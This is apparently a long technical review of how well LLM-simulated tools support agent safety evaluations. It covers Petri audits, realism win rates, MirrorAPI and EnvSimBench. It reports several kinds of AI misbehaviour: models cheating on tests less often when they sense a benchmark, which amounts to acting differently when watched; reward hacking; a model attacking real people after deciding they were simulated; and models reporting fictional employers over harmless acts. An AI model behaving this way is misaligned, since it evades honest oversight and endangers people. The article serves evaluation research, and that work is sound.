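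Counting failures needs more. Let *f* be the share of runs that the judge flags, *q* the share of those flags that are right, and *m* the share of all runs with a failure that the judge missed. The true failure rate in the simulated situations is

p = fq + m.

If ToolEmu's confirmation rate holds for its safest agent, the confirmed failure rate *fq* is 0.239 × 0.688, or about 16%. This is a lower estimate of the failure rate because reviewing flagged runs gives no information about *m*. Flag rates can also rank agents wrongly. Suppose the judge flags agent A in 24% of runs and agent B in 20%, but 60% of A's flags are right and 80% of B's are. Agent B then has a higher confirmed rate than A (16% compared with 14.4%), even though it was flagged less often.

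Even a perfect judge would measure a rate only for the tested situations, which an adversarial simulator picks for their danger. So a shop can't infer from the 23.9% rate how many of its customers will meet a failure. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports the same limitation. Its scores are mainly meaningful relative to those of other models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could provoke the behavior.

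Relative scores can also differ between benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four agent safety benchmarks and used Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare the rankings. They got 0.10. They classify none of the four benchmarks as using LLM-written tool replies, so simulated tools don't explain the disagreement. A model's safety rank seems to depend heavily on which dangers a benchmark covers.

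Rare failures are even harder to rule out. Anthropic ran 362 conversations per model for *Petri 2.0*. If none had contained a harmful payment, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 3/362, or 0.8%. A shop that can tolerate one such payment in 10,000 conversations would need about 30,000 conversations without one, and the bound would still apply only to conversations like those the simulator produced.

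Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment falls between finding failures and counting them. They told agents to stop whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Average safety rose by 0.40 points, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Each agent faced the same kind of simulator with and without the instruction, so some of the simulator's errors should cancel out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the instruction changes behavior, but weaker evidence about how much helpfulness is lost. Every case combined an ambiguous request with an adversarial simulator, where stopping is often right, and Claude 4 Sonnet stopped in 72% of cases. An agent that stops so readily could be much less helpful to customers who mostly ask for clear and valid refunds.

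The claim that discovery needs less fidelity therefore holds for false alarms, but not for situations the simulator never produces, such as a pending refund. A simulator used for discovery can be wrong about how often each reply occurs, but it has to produce every kind of reply that might cause the agent to make a mistake.

### Petri and its invented tools

A Petri test begins with a seed instruction, a plain-language description of the situation to explore. A language model called the auditor turns it into a scenario. The auditor writes the tested model's system prompt, plays the user, creates the tools and writes the result of every tool call. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. Afterwards, an LLM judge scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and flags the most worrying transcripts for human review.

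Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for "wrongdoing" that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been responding to a familiar story more than to any harm. Somebody has to read the transcripts to notice this, because a whistleblowing score alone would not show it.

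Petri is harder to validate than ToolEmu. ToolEmu's simulated Venmo has a real counterpart, so a developer could in principle compare their replies. A tool that Petri's auditor invents during an audit may have no real counterpart, and the simulator then usually can't get past level 1. The auditor also often writes its replies to bring out a particular behavior, because the seed instruction tells it to. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) evaluated only the last version of each Petri conversation, because the auditor has usually tried hardest by then. A failure rate from such conversations therefore measures how often the agent fails after repeated attempts by the auditor.

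*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) concludes that the behavior an auditor draws out can also depend on the context the researcher gives it. The paper tested this for flattery, compliance with harmful requests and reward hacking (getting a passing result without properly doing the task). This matters little when researchers are looking for failures, because they can try several contexts, but to estimate a failure rate they have to justify choosing one.

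### How realistic the simulated sessions look

Most tests of Petri's realism measure whether a model can tell an audit from real use. *Petri 2.0* separates clues in the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, from clues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool responses. Developers can generally avoid the environmental clues. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also added background detail to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent.

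Across Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models voiced suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3%. This is a relative drop, so a rate of 40% of conversations would fall to about 21%. The classifier alone cut the rate by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less initiative of their own. The transcripts suggested that some models missed the opportunities for misconduct because these now came later, among mundane material, which made the more realistic test worse at finding that behavior.

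A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Kissane and colleagues therefore used a different measure, the realism win rate. An LLM judge sees one audit transcript beside one real transcript and has to say which is real. Over *N* real transcripts,

win rate = (number of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as real) / N.

An audit that the judge can't tell from real use would have a win rate of about 50%. In the main experiment, a coding agent had to repair a program that was failing a test. No honest repair could pass the test, and the user had asked the agent not to change the test. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real standing instructions, tool definitions and program code.

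The researchers examined the judge's reasons for correctly spotting an audit. With real materials, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, but inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think the richer environments were harder for the auditor to track. Better materials made the sessions look more real overall, but the tool replies, if anything, became less consistent.

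The win rate also depends on the scenario. In a test of whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, the rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations that contained harmful requests also tended to lose to ordinary ones, so a low win rate doesn't prove that the simulator is poor. The samples of real transcripts were small, and one consisted of 25 of the first author's own coding sessions.

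Improving one part of the conversation may not make the whole more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes generators whose user messages were hard to distinguish from real ones, but the auditor's audits were no more realistic when it used one of them.

More computing can make audits more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has the auditor draft each action, collect criticism and revise it. Running four such loops in parallel, with two rounds each, raised the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 26%. Scores for concerning behavior rose slightly for two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5, so no constant correction would convert less realistic results into more realistic ones. Using a similar amount of computing for longer audits with more rollbacks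 turned up more concerning behavior, but in less realistic conversations. Testers would therefore choose the longer audits to find failures and the more realistic ones to estimate how often failures occur.

All these figures measure how closely an audit resembles real sessions on other tasks, not whether the real tool would have given the same reply to the same call. A flawless-looking refund record for a charge that doesn't exist would not lower the win rate. As validation, a realism win rate is therefore closer to ToolEmu's human review than to a comparison with Stripe.

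### When the tested model suspects a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a measurement only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does differs between models. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the programming task as their audits became more realistic. They warn that other models and tasks could give very different results.

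A newer model does appear to react to being told that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which models often cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The author calls these results very tentative, and they concern a single obvious cue in one environment. But if they hold, a tester could report a cheating rate of either 7% or 34% for the same model on the same task, depending on whether that line was included. An inconsistent tool reply might have the same effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

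Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an analysis of the model's internal activity during audits. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

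The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behavior matches its developers' intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reports the result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is a weaker condition than acting on it, so the 96% and the 43% don't conflict. Neither figure comes with evidence that simulated tools caused the suspicion.

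Both would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline from real use. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models the opening messages of real conversations that contained harmful requests, and roughly 1% of the replies raised the possibility of a test. Some suspicion therefore occurs even with real users' messages, and only the excess over that rate could be due to the test.

### Simulated and deployed behavior

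A rate measured in an audit can predict behavior in deployment only if the model acts the same way in both. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* states that audits rely on this assumption. No laboratory seems to have published a direct test of it, comparing an agent's failure rate with simulated tool replies to its failure rate on the same tasks in real use.

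Dish, an add-on to Petri for coding agents, runs the tested model inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with the real standing instructions and tool definitions. The auditor still writes the tool replies. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri from Anthropic, says that behavior under Dish is closer to that of the deployed agent. This is reasonable to expect because fewer parts of the test are simulated, but a higher win rate would not confirm it.

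Comparisons across benchmarks suggest that simulation may understate danger. Li and colleagues report that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently find more unsafe behavior than less realistic ones that test similar risks. One benchmark with real tools found unsafe behavior in 50–86% of its safety-vulnerable tasks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and grading, so these comparisons can't establish how much of the difference is due to simulated tools.

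*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Each audit continues a real session, and the researchers compare the continuation's realism win rate with that of the original session. This avoids penalizing the auditor for a real session that was odd and may have scored badly from the start. A shop could adapt the method by cutting off recorded refund conversations just before a tool call, having the simulator write the reply, and comparing the agent's next action with the one it took after Stripe's reply.

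The closest thing to evidence from outside a simulation is an accident during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In the replications, as in the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people.

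The replications reproduced the kind of failure that had occurred outside the simulation, which supports using simulated tests to find and study failures. A single incident isn't enough to tell whether the failure happens as often outside the simulation as in it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the shop's agent makes an improper refund because it believes the customer is fictional, it has still failed the test, since it could make the same mistake with a real customer.

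## MirrorAPI: a simulator trained on recorded API calls

ToolEmu and Petri use general-purpose models that have no records of the tools they imitate. MirrorAPI, released in March 2025, is a small model trained on recorded replies from more than 7,000 real tools. Its developers held back some of the recordings and compared them with the simulator's replies to the same requests. Those recordings serve as a referent, which ToolEmu's human review lacked.

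The tools are public APIs (application programming interfaces), which programs call over the internet for things like weather forecasts, sports scores and hotel listings. ToolBench, an earlier benchmark for agents, used thousands of APIs from the online marketplace RapidAPI. But the APIs kept changing or going offline, so an agent's score could change even if the agent had not. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a virtual server that stored replies from earlier calls and used GPT-4 Turbo to write replies for unavailable APIs. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes MirrorAPI, a simulator built to replace GPT-4 Turbo in that role.

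### From recorded calls to a simulator

1. GPT-4o wrote realistic scenarios for each API, then requests to fit them. The researchers sent 200 requests to every available API and recorded the replies.
2. They discarded most failed calls, including timeouts, missing services and refused logins. They kept about 10,000 failures caused by faulty arguments so that the simulator could learn to reject bad requests.
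3. GPT-4o compared the remaining replies with each API's documentation, and the researchers discarded any that contradicted it.
4. GPT-4o then wrote additional request-reply pairs, working from ten real examples at a time. These were meant to enlarge the dataset and help with APIs that had few recordings. The paper doesn't give the number of synthetic pairs.
5. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, wrote explanations of how the API probably worked for 44,440 of the pairs.
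6. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 95,272 pairs from 7,437 APIs and on the explanations.

The finished simulator can reply directly, which is the default, or write out its reasoning first. In both modes it receives only the API's documentation and the current request. Without the earlier calls it can't track state, so it can't distinguish the first $25 refund on a $100 charge from a fifth, which would exceed the charge.

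### Measuring the distance between two replies

The researchers used two automatic measures of similarity. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share. If *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word runs in the simulated reply that also occur in the real one, then

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where *B* is a penalty for replies shorter than the real one. For the other measure, a separate model converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the real and simulated vectors:

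S = (1/N) Σ cos(E(rₙ), E(sₙ)),

where *rₙ* and *sₙ* are the real and simulated replies to request *n*, and *E* is the conversion. Replies that point in the same direction score 1, which the paper prints as 100.

Neither measure gives extra weight to the field that matters. Suppose the real tool returns "Refund re_481 of $25.00 to the card ending 4242 has failed" and the simulator returns "Refund re_481 of $25.00 to the card ending 4242 has succeeded". Ten of the eleven words match, as do nine of the ten two-word runs, eight of the nine three-word runs and seven of the eight four-word runs. The BLEU score is 100 × (7/11)^(1/4), or about 89, yet an agent that reads the simulator's reply will tell the customer that the money is coming. Now suppose the real tool returns the "succeeded" message and the simulator returns "The $25.00 refund went through". The simulator's reply is correct, but BLEU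 in its basic form would score it 0 because the two replies share no four-word run.

Later researchers have been more careful about this. *Seer* (2026) also compares simulated replies with real ones, but it explicitly does not treat textual similarity as a measure of factual correctness. The grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) require the simulated reply to be of the same type as the real one, such as success or error.

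Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each simulated reply on a scale up to 10. GPT-4o was told to give a 10 to any reasonable reply that was consistent with the documentation and the request. It also saw the real reply, but was told not to score similarity to it. Its score is therefore closer to ToolEmu's plausibility review than to a comparison with the referent.

### Results on seen and unseen APIs

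The test set has 300 successful calls to APIs seen in training, and 200 successful and 100 failed calls to 49 unseen APIs. The table gives the judge's scores for all three groups and BLEU scores for the unseen APIs. The ranges cover three subsets of the seen APIs, with many, some or few training examples.

| Simulator | Judge: seen, successful | Judge: unseen, successful | Judge: unseen, failed | BLEU: unseen, successful | BLEU: unseen, failed |
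|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 2.27–3.33 | 2.99 | 1.71 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 3.92–4.76 | 5.93 | 2.06 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 4.06–4.26 | 4.45 | 3.72 | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| o1-preview | 4.11–6.11 | 7.67 | 1.81 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| MirrorAPI, direct | 8.63–8.76 | 6.86 | 8.28 | 35.6 | 89.9 |
| MirrorAPI, reasoning first | 8.79–9.01 | 6.51 | 8.64 | 31.6 | 84.9 |

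Training clearly worked for APIs the model had seen. MirrorAPI's direct replies for these APIs had BLEU scores of 74–86, compared with 10–15 for GPT-4o. Most of the benefit seems to come from the recordings. A version trained without the synthetic pairs or the explanations still scored 6.26 on successful calls to unseen APIs, compared with 6.86 for the full version and 2.99 for the untrained model.

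MirrorAPI's advantage is much smaller on successful calls to unseen APIs, where the judge rated o1-preview higher. MirrorAPI's score fell by almost two points from seen to unseen APIs, and it would probably have fallen further if both groups of calls had been equally hard. GPT-4o had no special training on either group but scored higher on the unseen one, which suggests that those calls were easier.

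On failed calls, however, MirrorAPI scores higher on unseen APIs (a BLEU score of 89.9) than on the APIs it trained on. This is probably because many APIs report a missing or invalid argument in similar words, which the model can learn and reuse for a new API. The 100 failures also come from only 22 APIs, so they are less informative than 100 unrelated failures would be.

### How much of the 2.06 is false success?

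GPT-4o scored 2.06 on failed calls. A judge could give a low mark for a false success, but also for an error message that names the wrong argument, so the score doesn't show how often GPT-4o reported that a failed call had succeeded. The paper doesn't count those cases either.

The prompt is probably a large part of the explanation. Under the default prompt, which also appears on the model page for StableToolBench's *MirrorAPI-Cache*, the error field "should remain empty" and the model is supposed to give an informative reply even if the arguments are incorrect. A model that followed these instructions exactly would return a false success for every faulty request. The reasoning prompt allows an error when there is "an issue with the input", and GPT-4o scored 3.72 with it. That prompt also instructs the model to work out how the API operates, so the permission to report errors may not account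 for the whole gain.

MirrorAPI was given the same instruction to leave the field empty, but its training paired that instruction with thousands of recorded errors, so it learned to ignore the instruction. GPT-4o had only the instruction. The gap between 2.06 and 8.28 therefore reflects both MirrorAPI's training and a bad prompt, and doesn't show how much training improves on careful prompting.

Prompted simulators sometimes return false errors instead of false successes. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a simulator given only the documentation often rejected valid requests because of constraints it had made up.

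MirrorAPI's rate of false success is also unpublished, but it can be roughly estimated from its BLEU score. Suppose the score of 89.9 is an average over replies, correct error messages score at most 100, and false successes score about 10.7, as GPT-4o's replies did. The share of false successes would then be at most (100 − 89.9)/(100 − 10.7), or about 11%. The estimate fails if the wrong replies resemble the right ones, as in the refund example.

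Some false successes do occur. In one example of a typical error, an airport search used the keyword "Yosemite, Banff, Galapagos". The real API returned an error saying that the combination of keywords was invalid, but MirrorAPI returned an empty list with "success" set to true. A judge following the instructions might well accept this, because an empty list is a reasonable answer to an odd search.

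### Agents in three environments

Someone comparing agents may not need every simulated reply to be accurate, as long as the agents get the same scores as they would with real tools. Guo and colleagues tested separately whether the scores match. They had GPT-4o write queries that each needed several APIs, and removed any that looked unsolvable. They then ran agents on the rest with the real APIs and dropped every query for which GPT-4o found that a tool wasn't working, which left 158 queries.

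Three models then attempted the queries in the real environment, in one simulated by GPT-4o and in one simulated by MirrorAPI. Each model worked both straight through and with a search method that lets the agent back out of a failed step and try another. For all six combinations of model and method, scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o were significantly lower.

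If GPT-4o's simulator was prone to false success, this could have lowered the scores rather than raised them, because most of these tasks require finding information, and a reply marked "success" doesn't help if the information is missing or wrong. In the airport search, for example, the real error could lead an agent to split the keyword into three searches and perhaps find the airports. If the agent instead gets a false success with an empty list, it has no reason to try again and may tell the user that there are no airports.

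False successes may not be the main cause, either. The researchers kept only queries whose tools worked, so most real calls probably succeeded. GPT-4o's replies to successful calls were also mediocre. The paper doesn't trace the lost points to particular replies.

The effect also depends on how the test is scored. One of the two scores, final answer completeness, comes from a model that is given only the query and the final answer. Under the instructions for this score, "nothing" counts as an answer after a reasonable attempt, and factual accuracy mostly doesn't count. The agent that wrongly reports no airports might therefore pass. In the refund test, a task is complete when the reply is "succeeded", so false successes would raise the completion score directly.

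Zhang and colleagues, who built Gecko, measured how simulated tool replies affect a judge that decides whether a whole task succeeded. With real tools, the judge recognized 96.7% of successful tasks and 87.5% of failed ones. With simulated tools, it still recognized 87.5% of failed tasks but only 91.3% of successful ones, so bad replies more often made successes look like failures than the reverse. If 60% of tasks really succeed, the judge would report a success rate of about 63% with real tools and 60% with simulated ones.

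### How strong is the match?

The close match with MirrorAPI is encouraging, but 158 queries are too few to establish a very precise match. At a true pass rate of 25%, the usual 95% interval extends nearly seven percentage points on either side. Each agent ran only once, and the published error bars cover only repeated grading of the same runs. An agent's average can also be similar in both environments even when its results on individual queries differ, because wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. Reporting the share of queries on which each agent had the same result in both environments would be more convincing. THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), the project's code repository, links to the queries, so others could attempt this comparison, at least for APIs that still work.

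A further result suggests that the simulator can change comparisons between agents. Guo and colleagues trained a second version, MirrorAPI-Cache, on recorded calls from StableToolBench and used it to run that benchmark. The search method raised ToolLLaMA v2's pass rate only from 22.8% to 22.9% and lowered GPT-4o's from 32.0% to 30.9%. On the older virtual server, THUNLP-MT reports a rise from 48.2% to 54.6% for ToolLLaMA v2. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to there being fewer failing APIs, which leaves less for a second attempt to fix. The grading model also changed between the two tests, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference. Their explanation is still plausible, and it matters when choosing an agent, because a simulator whose APIs rarely fail hides the advantage of an agent that recovers well from failures.

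MirrorAPI-Cache also provides the best evidence on how far the original simulator generalizes. On 200 held-out calls from StableToolBench, the original MirrorAPI scored 4.76 with the judge and 27.1 on BLEU. MirrorAPI-Cache, trained on about 110,000 similar calls, scored 8.82 and 84.9. The original had trained on requests that GPT-4o wrote for invented scenarios, and its high scores on its own test set didn't carry over to calls from an actual benchmark. In NASA's terms, its domain of validation covers the kinds of requests in that test set and can't be extended to another source of requests without a new comparison.

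### What the referent leaves out

Real recordings are a much better referent than reviewers' opinions, but NASA asks teams to examine how they collected their referent data. The researchers had a sensible reason for each filter, such as keeping bad data out of training. However, they filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the filters also made the test easier.

Removing replies that contradict their documentation removes the behavior that a simulator is least likely to predict. For example, GPT-4o might have flagged a real "pending" reply from Stripe because the refund tool's reference page omits that outcome. The recording would then have been removed, and a simulator would have lost no points for never producing a pending refund.

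Most kinds of failure are missing as well. The researchers acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't address connection problems and suggest changing the prompt or adding failures by hand. *MultiVerse* (2026) takes the second approach with coded services, using a program that injects errors at a set rate. These errors don't depend on a model's guess, but a developer still needs real data to choose the rate.

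Dropping queries with broken tools was necessary for a fair comparison, since simulated APIs are always available and real ones are not. But it limits the conclusion to cases where the real tools work, which is a serious restriction because many public tools failed when Somerstep and colleagues called them.

RapidAPI's catalog has far more sources of data, finance and sports information than payment tools, and payments is among the smallest categories in the training data. Good scores on simulating song charts and airport lists are therefore weak evidence that MirrorAPI can simulate refunds accurately.

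The pedigree of the recordings for MirrorAPI-Cache is unclear. Guo and colleagues describe them as real calls, but the benchmark's software can save both real and simulated replies in its cache. An assessor should ask where each record came from, because a simulator trained and tested on replies that another model made up could score well without resembling any real API.

This evidence could support level 2 of NASA's validation scale for a narrow use, such as comparing agents on lookup tasks while all the tools are working. The filters removed too much of the operating domain for the evidence to support level 3. The paper also sets no threshold for how closely the simulator must match the real tools.

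Other researchers have already used MirrorAPI beyond these limits. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used stored real replies where they could and MirrorAPI for the rest. They say that MirrorAPI reproduces authentication errors and service timeouts, although its developers had filtered both out of the data. It may produce such errors occasionally, but nobody has shown that they occur at the right times. NASA would require a warning with any result that depended on these errors.

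### What later work found

All the models in the MirrorAPI comparison date from 2024 or early 2025, so GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do with a better prompt. In late 2025, a prompted simulator built by Castellani and colleagues matched coded tools on 151 of 161 calls, including calls that should fail. Unlike the models in MirrorAPI's test, this simulator was given the tools' rules and starting state.

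Two other papers describe trained simulators. *GTM* (2025) trains a model to keep its replies consistent over several calls. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses 241,949 recorded pairs and checks each request with ordinary code before passing it to the language model, so a missing argument produces an error regardless of the prompt. However, the code can't catch a well-formed request that the real tool would reject.

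*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) simulated software services in 110 test scenarios to measure how often replies look right but contain wrong values. A scenario passed on structure if every reply had the right status and fields, and on values only if the values that the calling program read were also correct. A method that adapted real recorded replies passed on structure in 37% of scenarios but on values in only 7%. The real service declines charges above $100, but simpler replay methods approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no declined charges.

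A language model passed the check on values in 93% of scenarios when it had the service's source code and 18% when it didn't. Zhang also ran eight complete tests of calling programs against both the real services and the simulator, and each test had the same outcome on both. With so few tests, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%.

When the source code was missing, switching to a stronger model helped only slightly, while adding a single example reply raised the structural pass rate from 33% to 77%. The main obstacle was missing information about the service. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would probably improve error handling if the prompt allowed errors, but the newer model would still have no record of whether the shop has $25 in its Stripe balance.

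## EnvSimBench: testing whether simulators track changes of state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models simulate a tool when they are given its code and all the data it stores. For each of 400 tool calls, the model had to predict both the tool's reply and the data after the call. The seven models almost always left the data alone when a call should not change it, but they usually made a mistake when a call changed several things at once.

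### Where the correct answers come from

The calls come from an earlier project, *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote 191 small Python environments, each with its own data, rules and tools (about 19 tools on average). One environment manages mutual funds, and another handles logins on mobile phones. To check an environment, one language model sent it 100 requests, some deliberately faulty, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. For each request, a second model inspected the code, the reply and the changes to the data. Song and colleagues discarded any environment that failed more than 15% of these checks.

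Liu and colleagues then collected their test calls in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini acted as an agent in each environment for up to 30 steps.
2. At every step after the first, ordinary code recorded the tool call, the data before it, the reply, and the data after it.
3. The researchers sorted the calls by outcome and number of changes, then chose 400 from as many environments as they could, which came to 167. Of these calls, 20 failed, 80 succeeded without changing anything, and 300 made between one and twelve changes.

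The correct answer is whatever the environment's code did, so the scoring doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

An ordinary simulator has to work from the conversation so far. If *h* is the history of calls and replies, it computes

(ô, ŝ′) = f(h),

where *ô* is the predicted reply and *ŝ′* the predicted state after the call. In EnvSimBench the model instead computes

(ô, ŝ′) = f(s, a, code(a)),

where *s* is the true state before the call, *a* is the call, and *code(a)* is the program that carries it out. The model doesn't have to remember earlier calls, and a mistake on one call can't affect the next. A long test with an ordinary simulator is harder. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) had language models execute a simple abstract computer one step at a time, and their accuracy dropped significantly after 20 steps.

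Developers who have both the state and the code can usually run the code, so few would need an LLM tool simulator in this situation. The benchmark is more useful as a test of ability under favorable conditions, because a model that can't follow a tool's rules when given the code is unlikely to do better when it has to infer them.

In the engineers' terms, EnvSimBench is closer to verification than to validation, because it treats the code as the specification and checks whether the model follows it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their environments may differ from real systems in areas such as business logic, and that they don't model delays, network trouble or the error patterns of real services. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model can simulate Stripe.

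### Two scores for each call

Feedback Match (FM) is the share of calls for which the predicted reply is identical to the real one, character for character. Config Match (CM) is the share for which the predicted changes produce exactly the right data. Over *N* calls,

FM = (1/N) Σ 1[ôᵢ = oᵢ]

CM = (1/N) Σ 1[apply(Dᵢ, sᵢ) = s′ᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, *oᵢ* and *s′ᵢ* are the environment's actual reply and new state, and *Dᵢ* is the model's list of additions, modifications and deletions.

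For the $25 refund on a $100 charge, the correct reply is a refund record with the status "succeeded". The correct state has $75 left to refund on the charge, $25 less in the shop's balance, and a new entry for the refund. A simulator that returns the correct reply and updates both amounts but omits the new entry scores 1 on Feedback Match and 0 on Config Match.

Feedback Match can also penalize harmless differences in format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mostly because it returned the error message without its surrounding structure. Liu and colleagues therefore use Config Match as their main measure of whether a model followed the code.

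### Accuracy by number of changes

The table gives Config Match in percent for the seven models, all run without extended reasoning. The first column includes the 20 failed calls.

| Model | No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–12 | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 36 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 64 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 42.3 |
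| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 36 | 24 | 2 | 8 | 26 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68 | 28 | 36 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 56 | 24 | 30 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 37.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 72 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 64 | 24 | 28 | 22 | 2 | 4 | 28 | 41.0 |
| Number of calls | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 400 |

The 99–100% scores in the first column are easy to achieve, because a program that answered "nothing changed" to every call would score 100% there. That program would score 25% overall, and the best of the seven models reached only 42.3%. The other columns, which are more informative, show a Config Match of 36–72% for calls with one change, 0–4% for calls with five, and 4–28% for calls with seven to twelve.

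A refund makes at least three changes, so it falls in the range where these models were usually wrong. Stronger models released since then may do better.

Only 25 calls have exactly one change, and a few of the groups with more than seven changes contain just four to six calls each, so a single call can move those groups' scores by 17 to 25 percentage points. To address this, Liu and colleagues added a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to twelve. Config Match was 53–81% with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. For Gemini, the 95% intervals were 72–88% with one change and about 2–10% with five, so chance can't explain the decline.

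Liu and colleagues call the decline a "state-change cliff", placing it at three changes in some passages and at five in others. In the larger set, the decline looks more like a steep slope. Averaged over the seven models, Config Match falls from 68% with one change to 35%, 23%, 16% and 4% with two, three, four and five. Accumulating errors would account for much of this. If a model got each change right 68% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right about 15% of the time (0.68⁵). The observed 4% is lower, probably because calls with many changes tend to include harder ones, such as new log entries. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of the number of changes can't be separated from other causes of difficulty in the larger set.

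Scores partly recover above six changes because some calls repeat one simple change many times. In one environment, a tool blocks a range of dates in a rental property's calendar. Blocking ten days creates ten entries that differ only in their dates, and all six models compared got this right. Other calls overwrite every field of a single record with values supplied in the request. At least one model found the correct state for 15 of the 50 calls with seven or more changes, and all 15 were of these two kinds. In the larger set, the recovery is mostly limited to calls with exactly seven changes, where scores are 6–24%, compared with 0–10% for eight to twelve changes.

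The number of state changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. A simulator might correctly cancel an order of ten items, because each item gets the same new status, but fail on a single refund, which changes several different kinds of data.

### Five changes in one login

The tool verify_otp checks a one-time password, the short code a service sends to a phone during login. In the benchmark's example, a successful check changes five fields in three parts of the stored data. The table shows which models predicted each change correctly.

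| Prediction | Correct | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Password marked as used | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5, MiniMax, Qwen | GPT-5.4 |
| Attempt field | DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5, MiniMax, Qwen | Claude, GPT-5.4 |
| Session field | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5, Qwen | GPT-5.4, MiniMax |
| Verified flag | Claude, MiniMax, Qwen | DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 |
| Time of last verification | None | All seven |
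| Visible reply | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5, MiniMax, Qwen | GPT-5.4 |

Six of the seven models returned the correct reply, but none produced the correct state. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 made the same three changes and missed the same two. Their version of the data marks the password as used but has no verified flag. If the agent's next call depended on that flag, the simulator could reject it, and the agent couldn't fix this by resubmitting the password. A tester might then blame the agent for a failed login that would have succeeded with the real tool.

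Qwen came closest. It identified all five fields and got four right, but the time it wrote was 34 seconds later than the actual time. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes. Both score 0 on Config Match, although Qwen's version would be good enough for most agent tests.

### Wrong data behind a correct reply

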